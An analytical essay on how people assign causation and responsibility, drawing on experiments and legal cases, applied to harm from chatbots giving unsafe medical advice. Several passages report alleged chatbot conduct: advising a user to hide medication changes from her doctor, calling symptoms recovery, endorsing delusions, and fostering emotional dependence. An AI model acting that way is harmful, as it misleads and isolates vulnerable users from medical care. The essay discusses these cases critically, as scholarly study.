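The best-known evidence comes from *Causal judgment and moral judgment* (Knobe and Fraser, 2008). A receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. In practice both groups take them, despite her repeated emails. An assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left when she needs to write down an important message. Each participant rated their agreement with one statement on a scale from 1 to 7. Agreement averaged 5.2 that Professor Smith caused the problem and 2.8 that the assistant did.

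The problem occurred only because the professor and the assistant both took pens, and professors took pens as routinely as assistants did, so neither the causal structure nor frequency explains why participants were more inclined to say that the professor caused it. Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017) describe two follow-ups in *Normality and actual causal strength*. In one, the department allowed everyone to take pens, and participants were less inclined to say that the professor caused the problem. In the other, the professors always took pens although they weren't allowed to, and the assistants never did although they were allowed to. Participants still tended to pick the professor, so the rule affected their judgments more than the unusualness of an assistant taking a pen.

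Rules also affect how people judge omissions. In a story that Hitchcock and Knobe discuss, a factory machine breaks down because nobody oiled it. Oiling it was Lauren's job, not Jane's, though either could have prevented the breakdown. On a scale from 0 to 6, participants gave an average of 3.34 to the claim that Lauren caused the breakdown and 0.37 to the same claim about Jane. This is presumably why we would name the pharmacist who didn't check the prescription as a cause, but not the sister who didn't call, even if her call would have worked just as well.

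People may single out a rule-breaker as the cause of harm even when the rule has nothing to do with the harm. Reuter, Kirfel and colleagues (2014), in *The good, the bad, and the timely*, told participants about Alice and Zoe, who both use their company's central computer. Unknown to anyone, the computer sends an empty email to a non-existent address whenever two people are logged in at once. When both women logged in at 9 am and no rule applied, 81.5% of participants said both caused the email. In another version, the company allowed only Alice to log in during the morning, so that someone would always be free to answer the phone. When Zoe broke this rule and both women were logged in, 74 of 92 participants named Zoe alone. A company that released a medical chatbot before finishing a privacy review might similarly look like more of a cause of a patient's collapse, even though the review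 would not have tested the medical advice.

The order of events mattered less. When the women logged in half an hour apart and no rule applied, about 44% of participants named only the later one and about 40% named both. But when Zoe broke the rule by logging in first and Alice followed, 62.7% named Zoe alone and 14.7% named Alice alone. Timing is harder to apply to the medical case. Reuter and colleagues cite work suggesting that people tend to pick the last of several independent events, but the first in a series where each event triggers the next. The release, the reply and the man's stopping form such a series, while the pharmacist's lapse is independent of them and comes last.

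### Causal superseding

Breaking a rule also changes how much people think *someone else* caused the outcome. *Causal superseding* (Kominsky, Phillips and colleagues, 2015) begins with Carter v. Towne, a court case from 1870 in which the defendant had sold gunpowder to a child. The child's mother and aunt hid it in a place they knew the child could reach, and the child found it and was injured. The court held that the seller was not the cause, because the mother and aunt had been negligent.

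To test whether ordinary people reason this way, they ran four experiments in which one contribution to the outcome stayed the same and another varied. In the first, Sue buys the left half of a pair of bookends from an antique shop while Bill gets the right half from a friend. When Bill bought his half, participants gave a rating of 4.40 out of 7 for their agreement that Sue caused the couple to own the pair. When he stole it, her rating fell to 3.37 and his rose from 4.80 to 5.97. The second experiment adapted the story about the shared computer. Suzy's rating was 4.12 when her colleague Billy was allowed to log in and 2.13 when he wasn't.

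This explanation depends on whether an act was *sufficient* for the outcome. Selling the gunpowder was enough to injure the child only because the mother and aunt were careless. Their carelessness makes us imagine them being careful, and in that case the sale would have done no harm. The link between the sale and the injury therefore looks fragile, and the seller looks like less of a cause. If the mother and aunt had hidden the gunpowder in a reasonable place and the child had found it anyway, we would be less likely to imagine them acting differently.

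This account predicts that superseding disappears when either act would have been enough by itself, and it did. In the scenario, Suzy and Billy enter a room at the same time and set off a motion detector. When the detector needed two people, Suzy's rating was 4.11 if Billy was allowed to be there and 2.46 if he wasn't. When one person was enough, the two ratings were practically the same (4.62 and 4.53).

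In the running example, the wrong reply led to harm only because the pharmacist did not check it. If people learn that checking was the pharmacist's duty, they should rate the chatbot as less of a cause than if pharmacists had no such duty. Likewise, evidence that the company broke its own rules by skipping the tests should make the pharmacist seem less of a cause. Each side therefore has a reason to stress the other's misconduct, even if both agree on the sequence of events. If two chatbots both gave the bad advice and either would have been enough to cause the harm, pointing to the other's misconduct should not work as a defence.

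Kominsky and colleagues cite experiments in which participants held each of several people fully responsible when everyone's contribution was necessary. People therefore do not simply divide a fixed amount of causation among the contributors.

### From an ordering to a number

Once the tests for causation have identified the events that contributed to an outcome, the formal models of selection are meant to predict which of them people will emphasise.

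In *Graded Causation and Defaults*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2013) add to the HP definition an ordering of possible situations from more to less normal. To show that an event is a cause under the HP definition, we describe a situation, which they call a witness, in which the event is different and the outcome does not occur. They count an event as a cause only if it has a witness at least as normal as what actually happened. Among the remaining causes, one is a better cause than another if its most normal witness is more normal than the other's.

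Professor Smith is a better cause than the assistant because his witness, the situation in which he leaves the pens alone and she takes one, is more normal than hers, in which he takes one and she doesn't. In the medical case, the sister doesn't count as a cause if we consider her ringing less normal than her not ringing, but the pharmacist still does. The ordering may not rank every pair of situations, though. If we can't say whether it would be more normal for the pharmacist to check or for the man to keep taking his medicine, we can't say whether the pharmacist or the man is the better cause.

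This approach ranks causes but doesn't measure how far apart they are. *Following the FAD* reports that this theory and two related ones also conflicted with ordinary people's answers about several variations on a simple scenario. The paper proposes a repair based on the idea that people's causal claims express judgments of responsibility.

Icard and colleagues produce a number instead. Their model, which later authors call the necessity-sufficiency model, describes a person running through imagined alternatives. To judge whether C caused E, the person repeatedly does the following:

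1. Imagine C happening or not happening. The more normal C is, the more often the person imagines it happening.
2. If C does not happen in the imagined case, keep the other facts as they were and check whether E disappears. This tests whether C was necessary.
3. If C does happen, let the other facts vary and check whether E follows. This tests whether C was sufficient.

The causal strength of C is the proportion of checks that succeed. Write p for the probability that the person imagines C happening and q for the probability of the other cause. When the outcome needs both, C is always necessary, and it is sufficient whenever the other cause is present. The strength is therefore

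(1 − p) × 1 + p × q = 1 − p + pq.

When either cause would be enough, C is sufficient but not necessary, so the strength is simply p.

Quillien proposed a different measure in 2020, and Quillien and Lucas (2023) develop it in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*. People again imagine many alternatives, but they then judge C by how strongly it correlates with E across them. (This simple version applies when E does not affect C and nothing affects both.) When the outcome needs two independent causes, the correlation between C and E works out as

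√[q(1 − p) / (1 − pq)].

A correlation is used because a good cause should be one we can generalise from. Oxygen was necessary for a forest fire, but most imagined situations contain oxygen and no fire, so oxygen is a poor predictor of fire. Lightning is much more strongly correlated with fire.

### A rare reply and a willing user

Suppose harm occurs only if a chatbot gives an unsafe reply and the user is disposed to act on it. The reply is unsafe with probability 0.02, the user is disposed to act with probability 0.6, and the two are independent. We use the user's disposition rather than their decision because the decision comes after the reply, and because people may treat a voluntary choice differently from other causes.

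In the necessity-sufficiency model, a person judging the reply imagines a safe one 98% of the time, and no harm occurs. The other 2% of the time, they imagine an unsafe reply, and harm follows with probability 0.6. The reply therefore scores 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.992. When judging the user, 40% of the time the person imagines someone who wouldn't act on the reply, and no harm occurs. The other 60% of the time, they imagine someone who would, and harm follows only if the reply is unsafe, which has probability 0.02. The user's disposition therefore scores 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.412.

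A hypothetical set of 1,000 conversations illustrates the correlation model. Twenty contain an unsafe reply, and 12 of those end in harm, while none of the 980 with a safe reply do. In 600 of the conversations, the user would act on bad advice, and 588 of these end well. Harm therefore correlates much more strongly with unsafe replies (0.77) than with users who would act on bad advice (0.09).

These figures are based on the assumption that people imagine each alternative as often as it would occur. Quillien and Lucas argue that people also favor alternatives close to what really happened. In their full model, a person keeps each fact from the actual case with probability s and otherwise samples it according to its general probability. In their new experiments, s = 0.73 fitted best. With that value, a person would imagine the unsafe reply about 74% of the time, because it did occur, and the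 two scores would become 0.83 and 0.48.

The table adds one variation in which half of all replies are unsafe, and another in which unsafe replies are again rare, but so are users who would act on them.

| Unsafe reply | Willing user | Necessity-sufficiency (reply / user) | Correlation, s = 0 (reply / user) | Correlation, s = 0.73 (reply / user) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.99 / 0.41 | 0.77 / 0.09 | 0.83 / 0.48 |
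| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.80 / 0.70 | 0.65 / 0.53 | 0.73 / 0.64 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.10 / 0.14 | 0.65 / 0.65 |

When two causes are both needed for an outcome, the models always give the rarer one a higher score, but the size of the scores can differ sharply between models, as the last row shows. With more than two causes, the models can also rank the causes differently, and Quillien and Lucas used such cases to compare the models.

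In one experiment, a player draws a ball from each of four urns and wins by getting at least three coloured balls. Two urns contain one coloured ball in ten, and the other two contain nine in ten. The player draws four coloured balls and wins. No single draw was necessary, so the necessity-sufficiency model predicts that people will see the likely draws as more causal. The 37 participants instead gave the unlikely draws higher causal ratings, averaging 6.45 out of 9 against 5.35 for the likely ones, as the correlation model predicts. Similarly, if four safeguards failed and any three failures would have let a harm through, no single failure would pass the but-for test, but people would probably still single out the failures of the safeguards that rarely fail.

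Another experiment shows that people don't always single out the least likely event. The player drew from three urns, with chances of 5%, 50% and 95%, and needed two coloured balls to win. When all three draws succeeded, participants gave the 50% draw the highest causal rating (6.52, against 5.52 for the 5% draw and 5.12 for the 95% draw). In many of the alternatives that the correlation model generates, the 5% draw fails and the 95% draw succeeds, so the 50% draw determines whether the player wins. When the 95% draw failed and the other two succeeded, participants rated the 5% draw highest. The rules and probabilities were the same in both cases, so the change in ratings suggests that people stay close to what happened when they imagine alternatives.

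I would put more weight on the order of the scores in the medical example than on their exact values. Both models describe average ratings in simple games and short stories, and nobody knows the real probability that a user is "disposed to act".

### When unsafe replies are common

If the probability of an unsafe reply rises from 0.02 to 0.5, the reply's score in the necessity-sufficiency model falls from 0.99 to 0.80, and the user's score rises from 0.41 to 0.70. At a probability of 0.8, the user's score is higher than the reply's, at 0.88 compared with 0.68. Scores in the correlation model change in the same direction. So the more often a chatbot gives dangerous advice, the less its advice stands out as the cause of any one injury, and the more likely people should be to ask why the user trusted it.

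This result is awkward because a chatbot that fails half the time injures far more people than one that fails one time in fifty. The two facts are compatible because the failure rate affects how many people are harmed, while the scores describe what stands out in one case. But the result suggests that people's sense of "the" cause is a poor guide to how dangerous a product is.

It also creates a problem for the idea that people single out the cause where intervention would work best. Hitchcock and Knobe accept that people will not always pick the best target. Relying on what is statistically normal seems likely to mislead them here, because a developer can correct a common fault once for everyone, while changing the habits of millions of users is slow and may be impossible.

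The effect may be limited because Icard and colleagues intend p in the necessity-sufficiency model to combine how common an event is with whether it ought to happen. They leave open how the two combine. An unsafe medical reply ought not to happen, however common it is. Similarly, participants in the pen study named the professor as the cause even though professors took pens all the time. If people firmly believe that chatbots must not give such advice, p could stay low even when half the replies are unsafe, but it could rise if they come to see bad advice as normal for chatbots.

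What people know also matters. Most users and newspaper readers don't know how often a chatbot gives unsafe replies, while the developer may have measured it. In *Statistical norm effects in causal cognition*, Kirfel and Lagnado call what the people in a story know an often neglected factor, and they control for it when testing the necessity-sufficiency model. Without that control, a rating that seems to reflect how rare an action was may partly reflect whether the person who acted could have expected the result.

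The last row of the table covers the opposite case, where the user is unusual. The man who replaced his table salt with sodium bromide might be an example, because few people who read such a suggestion would follow it for three months. If only one user in a hundred would act on an unsafe reply, the user's disposition scores slightly higher than the reply in the necessity-sufficiency model. A company therefore has a reason to emphasise how unusual the user's behaviour was, while the user's family has a reason to emphasise the chatbot's.

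### Which norms apply to a chatbot

Everyone in the pen story knows the rule, and people have fairly settled expectations about pharmacists. But people can judge a chatbot's reply against several standards, and the same reply may be normal by one and abnormal by another.

People could presumably single out a chatbot as the cause of harm because it departed from its design, even if it is incapable of wrongdoing. Hitchcock and Knobe count the way an artefact is supposed to work as a prescriptive norm. They described a machine that short-circuits if a black wire and a red wire both touch the battery. Only the black wire is supposed to touch it, but one day both do. Although wires are incapable of wrongdoing, participants gave 4.9 out of 7 to the statement that the red wire's contact caused the short circuit and only 2.7 to the same statement about the black wire.

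The most obvious standard for judging a chatbot's reply is the chatbot's usual behaviour, but we have to decide which replies to compare it with. An unsafe reply might be rare for the latest version of a chatbot but common for an older one, or for any version after several hundred messages. In Bowen Wan's case, most of the replies to her questions about tapering her epilepsy medicine did not direct her to a doctor, so leaving this out was normal within those conversations but abnormal compared with what people expect of medical information in general.

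A developer's published rules seem to offer a firmer standard. If a company states that its chatbot must never tell anyone to stop a prescribed medicine, a reply that does so is a clear violation. If the company had promised nothing, people would have less basis for calling the same reply a failure. Because companies write these rules themselves, using only this standard would reward them for being vague.

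The company may also write rules for users. Suppose its terms tell people not to rely on the chatbot for medical decisions, but millions do anyway. This has the same structure as the pen story, with the user in the professor's place. The experiments suggest that observers would see the user as more of a cause and, through superseding, the chatbot as less of one. But observers might not accept the rule. Hitchcock and Knobe tie the moral force of a policy to whether it is just and serves some social good, so a small-print warning that contradicts the company's advertising may have little moral force.

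The third standard is that of a human professional. A pharmacist who told a stranger he could stop his medicine, without asking what it was for, would break a basic rule of the job. By this standard the chatbot's reply looks highly abnormal, even if every other chatbot would have given it. The comparison is fairer if the chatbot answers in the confident tone of a doctor and the company promotes it for health questions, because people then have some reason to expect a doctor's care.

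I think the professional standard is the best of the three for advice that can injure people, because it depends on what the patient needs and neither side in the dispute can change it. It needs some adjusting, since no doctor answers millions of people a day and a chatbot can't examine anyone. But a chatbot can simply ask what a medicine is for before saying that someone can stop taking it.

These choices are partly moral, so people who disagree about morals may also disagree about causes. Icard and colleagues describe a study of abortion and euthanasia in which people with opposing moral views gave opposing causal judgments about those who performed the acts. People who think it is wrong to release a medical chatbot without testing it may see the release as a cause of the man's harm, while people who regard early release as ordinary business may trace the harm to the chatbot's reply or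 to the man himself.

Norms also affect how people judge someone who removes a safeguard. Suppose Mike knocks over a bottle and Peter stops Jack from catching it. The spill depended on both Mike and Peter, but *Norms moderate causal judgments in cases of double prevention* notes that most people would consider Mike more of a cause, though such judgments vary with norms. A developer who switches off a filter that would have caught a dangerous reply is in Peter's position. Whether people name the developer as a cause may depend on whether switching it off was routine or against the rules.

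### Why norms matter at all

The explanation that norms guide which alternatives we imagine has two main rivals. One is Alicke's culpable control model. As Reuter and colleagues describe it, we react spontaneously to a person's bad motives, a broken rule or a bad result by wanting to blame the person. We then exaggerate how far the person caused, intended or foresaw the outcome to justify that blame.

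The other rival explanation is that people asked about causation answer a question about responsibility. Sytsma, Livengood and Rose (2012), in *Two types of typicality*, argue that the ordinary concept of causation is inherently normative, at least when we apply it to agents. On this view, "Smith caused the problem" means something closer to "Smith is responsible for the problem". Samland and Waldmann similarly think that norms affect how participants understand the question, leading them to rate who is accountable.

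All three views explain the pen case, because the professor broke a rule, people can blame him and he is accountable. To distinguish between the views, researchers need cases in which only some of these three things are true.

One way to test whether blame drives these judgments is to make the outcome good. In another story from Hitchcock and Knobe, a hospital forbids the use of a certain drug for kidney problems because of its dangerous side effects. A patient can get it only if a pharmacist confirms that it is in stock and a doctor approves it. Both sign, although the doctor's approval breaks the policy, and the patient recovers with no ill effects. Participants rated the doctor's decision as more of a cause of the recovery than the pharmacist's (3.9 against 2.5), even though there was no bad result to blame anyone for. Superseding, in which one person's rule-breaking makes another person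 seem less of a cause, also occurs when the outcome is good. In the computer experiment by Kominsky and colleagues, when the double login happened to delete dangerous viruses, Suzy's causal rating still fell from 4.27 to 2.90 if Billy had broken the rule.

These results count against a simple version of the blame account. They are weaker evidence against the view that people are judging responsibility, since someone can be responsible for a recovery. The red and black wires are harder to reconcile with that view. Sytsma and colleagues could reply that they were talking about agents, but they would then need a separate explanation for why judgments about wires follow the same pattern.

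The strongest evidence comes from cases in which either of two acts would have been enough to produce the outcome. The necessity-sufficiency model gives each act a strength of p in these cases, so an abnormal act should seem *less* causal than a normal one. Icard and colleagues tested this with 426 participants and four stories, including the motion detector. When the outcome needed both people, Billy's average rating was higher if he broke a rule than if he didn't (5.61 versus 3.37). When either person was enough, his rating was lower if he broke a rule (3.25 versus 4.18). A second experiment found the same reversal for events that were merely unlikely. It is hard to see why wanting to blame Billy, or judging him accountable, would make people say that he caused less.

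Blame may still contribute. In the one story with a good outcome, breaking a rule raised the ratings less than in the others, and Icard and colleagues suggest that people may be reluctant to credit a wrongdoer with a good result. They acknowledge that several processes could be involved.

Reuter and colleagues found that participants were more likely to say that neither of two people caused a result when the result was bad. When Alice and Zoe logged in together and no rule applied, 11.1% of participants said that neither woman caused the result if the computer sent an empty email, and 43.2% said so if it deleted important customer information. Neither the norm account nor the blame account predicts this difference, because no norm had changed and participants blamed the women no more in the second case. Reuter and colleagues suggest that we are reluctant to call someone the cause of a bad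 outcome they neither intended nor foresaw, because that would amount to holding them responsible for bad luck. If this is right, people will be more willing to say that a developer caused a harm when they believe the developer foresaw it.

On balance, the evidence favours the view that norms affect causal judgments by changing which alternatives we imagine, with judgments of blame and responsibility adding to the effect in some cases. The reversal is the main reason, though it comes from short stories in which the participants knew exactly how everything worked. The distinction matters for interpreting a survey in which most people say that a chatbot caused a death. Respondents may be reporting which alternative stood out to them, which would reveal what they regard as normal for chatbots, doctors and patients, or they may be saying who should answer for the death. Researchers could separate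 the two by asking what would have happened if the chatbot had replied differently and, in another question, who should be held to account.

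## When the user's own choice breaks the causal chain

In the causal model of the running example, the man stops his medicine if either source tells him he may, just as a forest burns if lightning strikes it. Many people would object that the chatbot only produced some words and that the man, unlike a forest, decided how to respond.

The best-known version of this objection comes from *Causation in the Law* (1959), by the legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Summers (2018), in *Commonsense causation in the law*, finds two main principles in the book. One is that people pick out abnormal events as causes, which the experiments on norms have since supported. The other, which he calls the choice principle, is that a "free deliberate and informed act" by someone who takes advantage of a situation breaks the causal connection between whatever created the situation and the outcome. This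 holds even if the act was natural and probable, so the principle can apply where nothing abnormal happened.

Hart and Honoré give the example of a man, A, who throws a lighted cigarette into bracken, which catches fire. Just as the flames are about to die out, a stranger, B, deliberately pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. B's act displaces A's as the cause. If a light breeze had revived the flames instead, we would trace the fire back to A.

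To say that B "breaks the chain" is a figure of speech. The forest would not have burned without the cigarette, and a causal model of the fire would list both acts as causes. The choice principle concerns attribution, or whom we hold to account once we know how something happened. Someone can therefore accept that a chatbot's reply was an actual cause of harm and still say that the harm is the user's own doing. (Courts have their own rules for when a suicide or a crime has this effect.)

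### What makes a choice free, deliberate and informed

Roughly, a choice is free if nothing forces the person to make it. Hart and Honoré thought that panic, or a legal or moral obligation, could make an act less than free. Glanville Williams, a criminal lawyer who built on their work, gave a longer list of conditions, which *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021) quotes and criticises. The later person must have "reached responsible years", be of sound mind, know fully what he is doing, and not be under intimidation, pressure or stress that the earlier person's conduct caused.

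A chatbot can put pressure on a user who depends on it emotionally, for instance by replying that it would be hurt if he turned to anyone else, though it can't threaten him with physical violence. Isolation also takes away freedom by removing people who might have offered him an alternative. Bowen Wan's family alleges that ChatGPT at one point advised her not to tell her doctor about reducing her epilepsy medicine. If so, reducing it was still her choice, but she made it without her doctor, the person best placed to talk her out of it.

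It is unclear how much pressure makes a choice unfree. In *Kennedy*, an English case, the defendant supplied a drug to an addict, who injected it himself and died. The House of Lords treated the addict's decision as voluntary and informed, so it held that the defendant had not caused the death. *Novus Actus and Beyond* points out that philosophers use the addict reaching for his drug as a standard example of someone who is not free. If a choice driven by craving is still free, a court following the same rule would probably say the same of a choice driven by attachment to a chatbot.

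Ordinary people may not require a choice to be free before they treat it as the cause. Summers wrote in 2018 that nobody had yet tested this. A 2006 study by Woolfolk and colleagues comes close, though it measured responsibility rather than causation. Participants read about a hostage who killed another hostage, and they held him less responsible the more effectively the hijackers had restricted his alternatives.

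In their first edition, Hart and Honoré counted an act as "deliberate" only if the person intended the consequence that followed. In the second, published in 1985, they called this a mistake and required only that he treat the situation as an opportunity for some course of conduct. The man in the running example meant to stop his medicine but not to fall ill, so his act meets only the later requirement. Summers finds the experimental results on intended consequences contradictory, so they don't settle which version fits ordinary judgment.

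A user whose chatbot agrees with everything can still intend what he does, but the chatbot never prompts him to reconsider. A friend who heard the same plan ten times would probably object at least once. This matters most for people who tend to act on impulse, such as some teenagers and people in a manic episode. An impulsive act can be intentional without being deliberate in the everyday sense of "thought over", and the revised wording does not clearly exclude such acts.

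False information is the most direct way to make a choice uninformed. It can also keep the user from noticing the error. Wan's family alleges that ChatGPT described her symptoms as part of recovery, and someone who believes this will take each new symptom as a reason to continue. Constant agreement can have a similar effect when the user already holds a false belief. A reply that endorses a delusion looks like a second opinion to the person who has it. A child may understand every word of an answer without knowing that a confident answer can be wrong.

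It is harder to say how much the person has to know. In *Field*, another English case, a man spent months secretly drugging someone who had named him in his will, to make the victim think he was losing his mind. One evening he encouraged the victim to drink heavily, intending the drink to kill him, and the victim died. The trial judge told the jury that the decision to drink was informed only if the victim knew of this intention. The Court of Appeal agreed, comparing the victim to a weak swimmer who goes out to sea because a false friend has promised to rescue him.

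*Novus Actus and Beyond* objects that the two cases differ. The friend's secret intention makes the swim more dangerous, whereas the whisky is equally strong whatever the person pouring it wants. If this is right, the user needs to know facts about his adviser when they change the risk of taking the advice. One such fact is that the developer never tested the chatbot's medical advice. A general notice that the chatbot can make mistakes gives him some information, but he can't learn from it that this particular answer is wrong.

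Williams's conditions are either met or not, which makes them hard to apply to people who are young or mentally ill. A 15-year-old can make an informed choice about many things, and most people diagnosed with depression can decide whether to take a medicine. If we treated nobody with a mental illness as choosing freely, anyone who advised them could become the cause of whatever they did next. It seems better to ask whether the person's age or illness affected this particular decision, for instance by keeping them from seeing an alternative.

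### Voluntary acts in experiments

Hart and Honoré relied on their own sense of how people use the word "cause". The legal scholar Jane Stapleton called their account of voluntary conduct "a remarkable departure from ordinary usage", but Summers notes that she offered no evidence either. Psychologists have since collected evidence on how people use the word.

McClure, Hilton and Sutton tested the bracken fire in 2007. Participants gave a higher causal rating to a person who fanned the flames than to a wind that did the same, and to a person who started the fire than to lightning. Abnormality can't easily explain the second result, because lightning is unusual too. Hilton, McClure and Sutton (2010) compared voluntary acts with natural events in stories involving a car, an avalanche and a train. Summers cites this study as one of several in which people preferred the voluntary cause even when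 both kinds of cause made the outcome equally likely.

Judgments of causation also depend on what the person intended and could foresee. Lagnado and Channon (2008), in *Judgments of cause and blame*, described sequences of events that ended badly and asked people to rate the key events. Participants rated intentional acts as more causal and more blameworthy than unintentional acts or physical events. They also gave higher ratings to acts whose results the person could foresee. These findings have opposite implications for a misinformed user who stops his medicine, because he acts intentionally but has no reason to expect that he will fall ill.

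A chatbot can persuade its user to act, whereas A's cigarette in the bracken fire case only gave B something to pour petrol on. *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain of Events* (Cheung, Qiao and Lagnado, 2024) describes a case in which one person does prompt the other. Adam instructs Ben to attack Veronica, who dies of her injuries. Ben says he would not have attacked her without Adam's instruction. When 90 participants rated each man freely from 0 to 100, they gave Ben 89.9 for causal responsibility and Adam 75.0. Ben also scored higher for blame (91.0 against 83.4) and deserved punishment (87.7 against 79.9).

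Ben's decision to attack therefore lowered Adam's rating, but not close to zero. This is consistent with Hart and Honoré's principle, which covers only a later person who is not acting in concert with the earlier one. It also suggests that people find it natural to hold two people responsible for the same death when one acted on the other's words. Months of planning with a chatbot look more like Adam and Ben's meeting than the two strangers in the bracken, although it is debatable whether a chatbot can share a purpose with anyone.

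In a second study, with 99 participants, some read a version in which Veronica survives with a permanently damaged leg and later dies in a fall caused by the injury. Her later contribution to her own death lowered both men's ratings for causal responsibility compared with the original story, but their average ratings were still above 75. Participants also thought her death was less foreseeable to both men in this version.

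Their third study divided 136 participants among four versions of the story, which varied what each man wanted. Participants who read that Adam told Ben to kill Veronica rated the two men about equally causal (88.9 for Adam and 91.8 for Ben). Those who read that he told Ben only to "rough up" Veronica gave Adam 80.3 and Ben 95.4. Whether Ben himself meant to kill her made no detectable difference. The case in which Adam did not intend the death is the closer comparison for a company that sells a chatbot, since the company presumably doesn't want its customers harmed. But all three studies involved a violent death, and many ratings were close to the top of the scale, which left little room for differences to show. Carro and Lagnado found a different order when an AI carried out the instructions.

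### Links that hold and links that need a coincidence

Voluntary acts may have a special status partly because they tend to succeed in a wide range of circumstances. If rain had put out B's petrol fire, he, unlike a breeze, could have come back the next day to try again. Summers describes evidence that people judge intentional acts to be more *robust* in this sense than unintentional ones.

Suppose one person leaves a pan of oil on a lit stove and goes out. Another leaves a glass bowl on a windowsill, and during the ten minutes when the sun is at the right angle, the bowl focuses sunlight onto a newspaper that someone has just put down. Both houses burn down, and both people's acts pass the but-for test. But the link between the pan and the fire is more robust, because the pan would have started a fire on almost any day, while the bowl needed a coincidence.

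*Causal Responsibility and Robust Causation* (Grinfeld, Lagnado and colleagues, 2020) tested whether robustness affects how people judge one another. In the first experiment, 102 participants watched a player throw a dart that determined how many dice a computer would roll. The player won if the dice added up to at least 6, and the chance of that was about 17% with one die, 72% with two and 95% with three. When the player won, the more dice the throw had earned, the more causal participants rated the throw and the more responsible they rated the player. Hitting a ring slightly closer to the centre made no difference to the ratings unless it earned another die.

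Three dice also make a win more likely, so this experiment can't separate robustness from probability. A later experiment with 20 students separated the two. In its scenario, candidates for a job at Google faced an exam on one of two topics without knowing which. Three days of study spread over both topics gave a 50% chance of passing whichever came up. Three days on a single topic gave a 70% chance if it came up and 30% if it didn't, which also averages 50% if the topics are equally likely. Other candidates studied for five days. Participants held successful candidates more responsible for passing if they had covered both topics (69.8 out of 100) than if they had studied only the topic that came up (52.8).

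Grinfeld and colleagues then asked 60 students about similar candidates. Half rated how responsible each candidate was for the result, and half rated how far the candidate's studying had caused it. Robustness again raised the responsibility ratings, but it lowered the causal ratings, which were 76.4 for studying only the topic that came up and 63.6 for studying both. This is probably because people judge responsibility from the candidate's point of view before the exam, but judge causation in light of the topic that actually came up.

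A chatbot could reply in two ways to the man who asks about his medicine. In the first case, it says falsely that the manufacturer has recalled the medicine and that every patient should stop taking it today. Almost any user who believed this would stop. In the second, it says correctly that the medicine can cause tiredness, and the man stops only because he also slept badly, has a job interview that afternoon and has just heard a neighbour blame her tablets for the same problem. His stopping may depend on the reply in both cases, but in the second he would have kept taking the medicine if almost anything about his day had been different.

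For a vulnerable user, whether the causal link counts as robust depends on what we vary. Suppose a reply would have no effect on most people but would persuade a particular man with paranoid delusions whatever his circumstances. The link is robust across changes in his life but fragile across users. The company will prefer to vary the user, and his family will prefer to vary his circumstances. We can't settle which to vary by probability. Knobe, in *Woodward on Invariance across Background Conditions*, argues that which variations people consider depends on their value judgments as well as on how likely they think the variations are. Anyone who excuses the reply because a healthy user would have ignored it is assuming that the product only has to be safe for healthy users.

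A link that is fragile for any one user can also become predictable across many. If one user in 10,000 would act on a particular remark, and a million users read it, about 100 will act on it. Each case might seem like a fluke, but releasing a chatbot that makes the remark leads to harm in almost any circumstances. This is another reason to test the release separately from the reply.

The exam experiments are also a limited guide here because the candidates wanted to pass, and Grinfeld and colleagues designed their theory for results that a person intends. When candidates failed, participants held those who had studied both topics less responsible, although their chance of failing was equally stable. The experiments don't establish whether robustness increases responsibility for a harm that nobody wanted.

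### Manipulation

A manipulated person may do exactly what he wants and still seem less responsible for it. Murray and Lombrozo (2017), in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, tried to find out which part of manipulation has this effect. In one of their six stories, a businessman jumps up from his café table to knock it over and kill a man called Cedric. In one version, he does this after a pigeon drops a nut into his coffee and splashes him. In another, a tourist who wants Cedric dead has put a pill in the coffee, and the drug makes the businessman desperate to kill someone.

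The first experiment had 480 participants. Murray and Lombrozo averaged the participants' ratings of causation, free will, blame and moral responsibility into a single score from 1 to 7. Across the six stories, the person in the businessman's position scored 5.74 when something like the pigeon triggered his action and 3.52 when someone had manipulated him.

Later experiments added the features of manipulation one at a time. The second person's score did not change significantly when the first cause became a human rather than an animal or object, when that human acted on purpose, or when he foresaw what the second person would do. The table shows the average scores for the remaining features, in the versions where the second person meant to kill.

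| Feature of the first person's influence | Second person's score without it | With it | First person's score without it | With it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| He intends the second person's act | 5.83 | 5.47 | 3.86 | 4.95 |
| He also intends the death | 5.44 | 4.87 | 5.13 | 6.11 |
| He achieves it by bypassing the second person's reasoning | 5.42 | 3.63 | 5.90 | 6.50 |

"Bypassing" means the act no longer depends on the person's own beliefs, deliberation and decisions in the normal way, as when a drug implants the desire to kill. Only bypassing produced a large drop. The smaller drops deserve little weight, because scores varied about as much between different participants judging the same arrangement. In both of the last two rows, the first person intends the death and brings it about by changing the second person's surroundings, but the second person scored 4.87 in one and 5.42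 in the other.

Conversation seldom bypasses anyone's reasoning in this way. A user who believes a false statement still reasons, but from a false premise, which can reduce his responsibility. A 2012 study by Sripada, described by Murray and Lombrozo, suggests that manipulation excuses people partly because it distorts their information and partly because the resulting act does not reflect who they really are. The second reason might apply to a user whose values have shifted over months of intimate conversation, although people also change after conversations with friends, and we don't usually call the result inauthentic.

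The manipulator's intentions also seem to matter. In work by Phillips and Shaw (2015), summarised by Murray and Lombrozo, a group of workers attack a village. Participants blamed the workers less if the government had intentionally manipulated them into attacking than if it had influenced them unintentionally. Feltz (2013) found that manipulation by a brain tumour excused people significantly less than manipulation by another person. If people think a chatbot has no intentions, they may excuse its users less than they would excuse people manipulated by a human using the same words.

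### Can giving someone reasons cause his act?

Williams thought that, for purposes of responsibility, a person's will is the "prime cause of his behaviour". *Novus Actus and Beyond* traces this idea to philosophers who held that only one person's will can control an act, and that the act belongs to that person alone. On this view, if you give me reasons to do something, what I do next is still my own act, because I consider your reasons and could reject them.

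This view has much in its favor. It treats adults as capable of making up their own minds. It also explains why we don't hold a novelist responsible for every reader who copies a character, or a doctor responsible when a patient refuses an operation after hearing an honest description of its risks. Without a limit like this, responsibility for almost any act would extend to everyone who had ever influenced the person.

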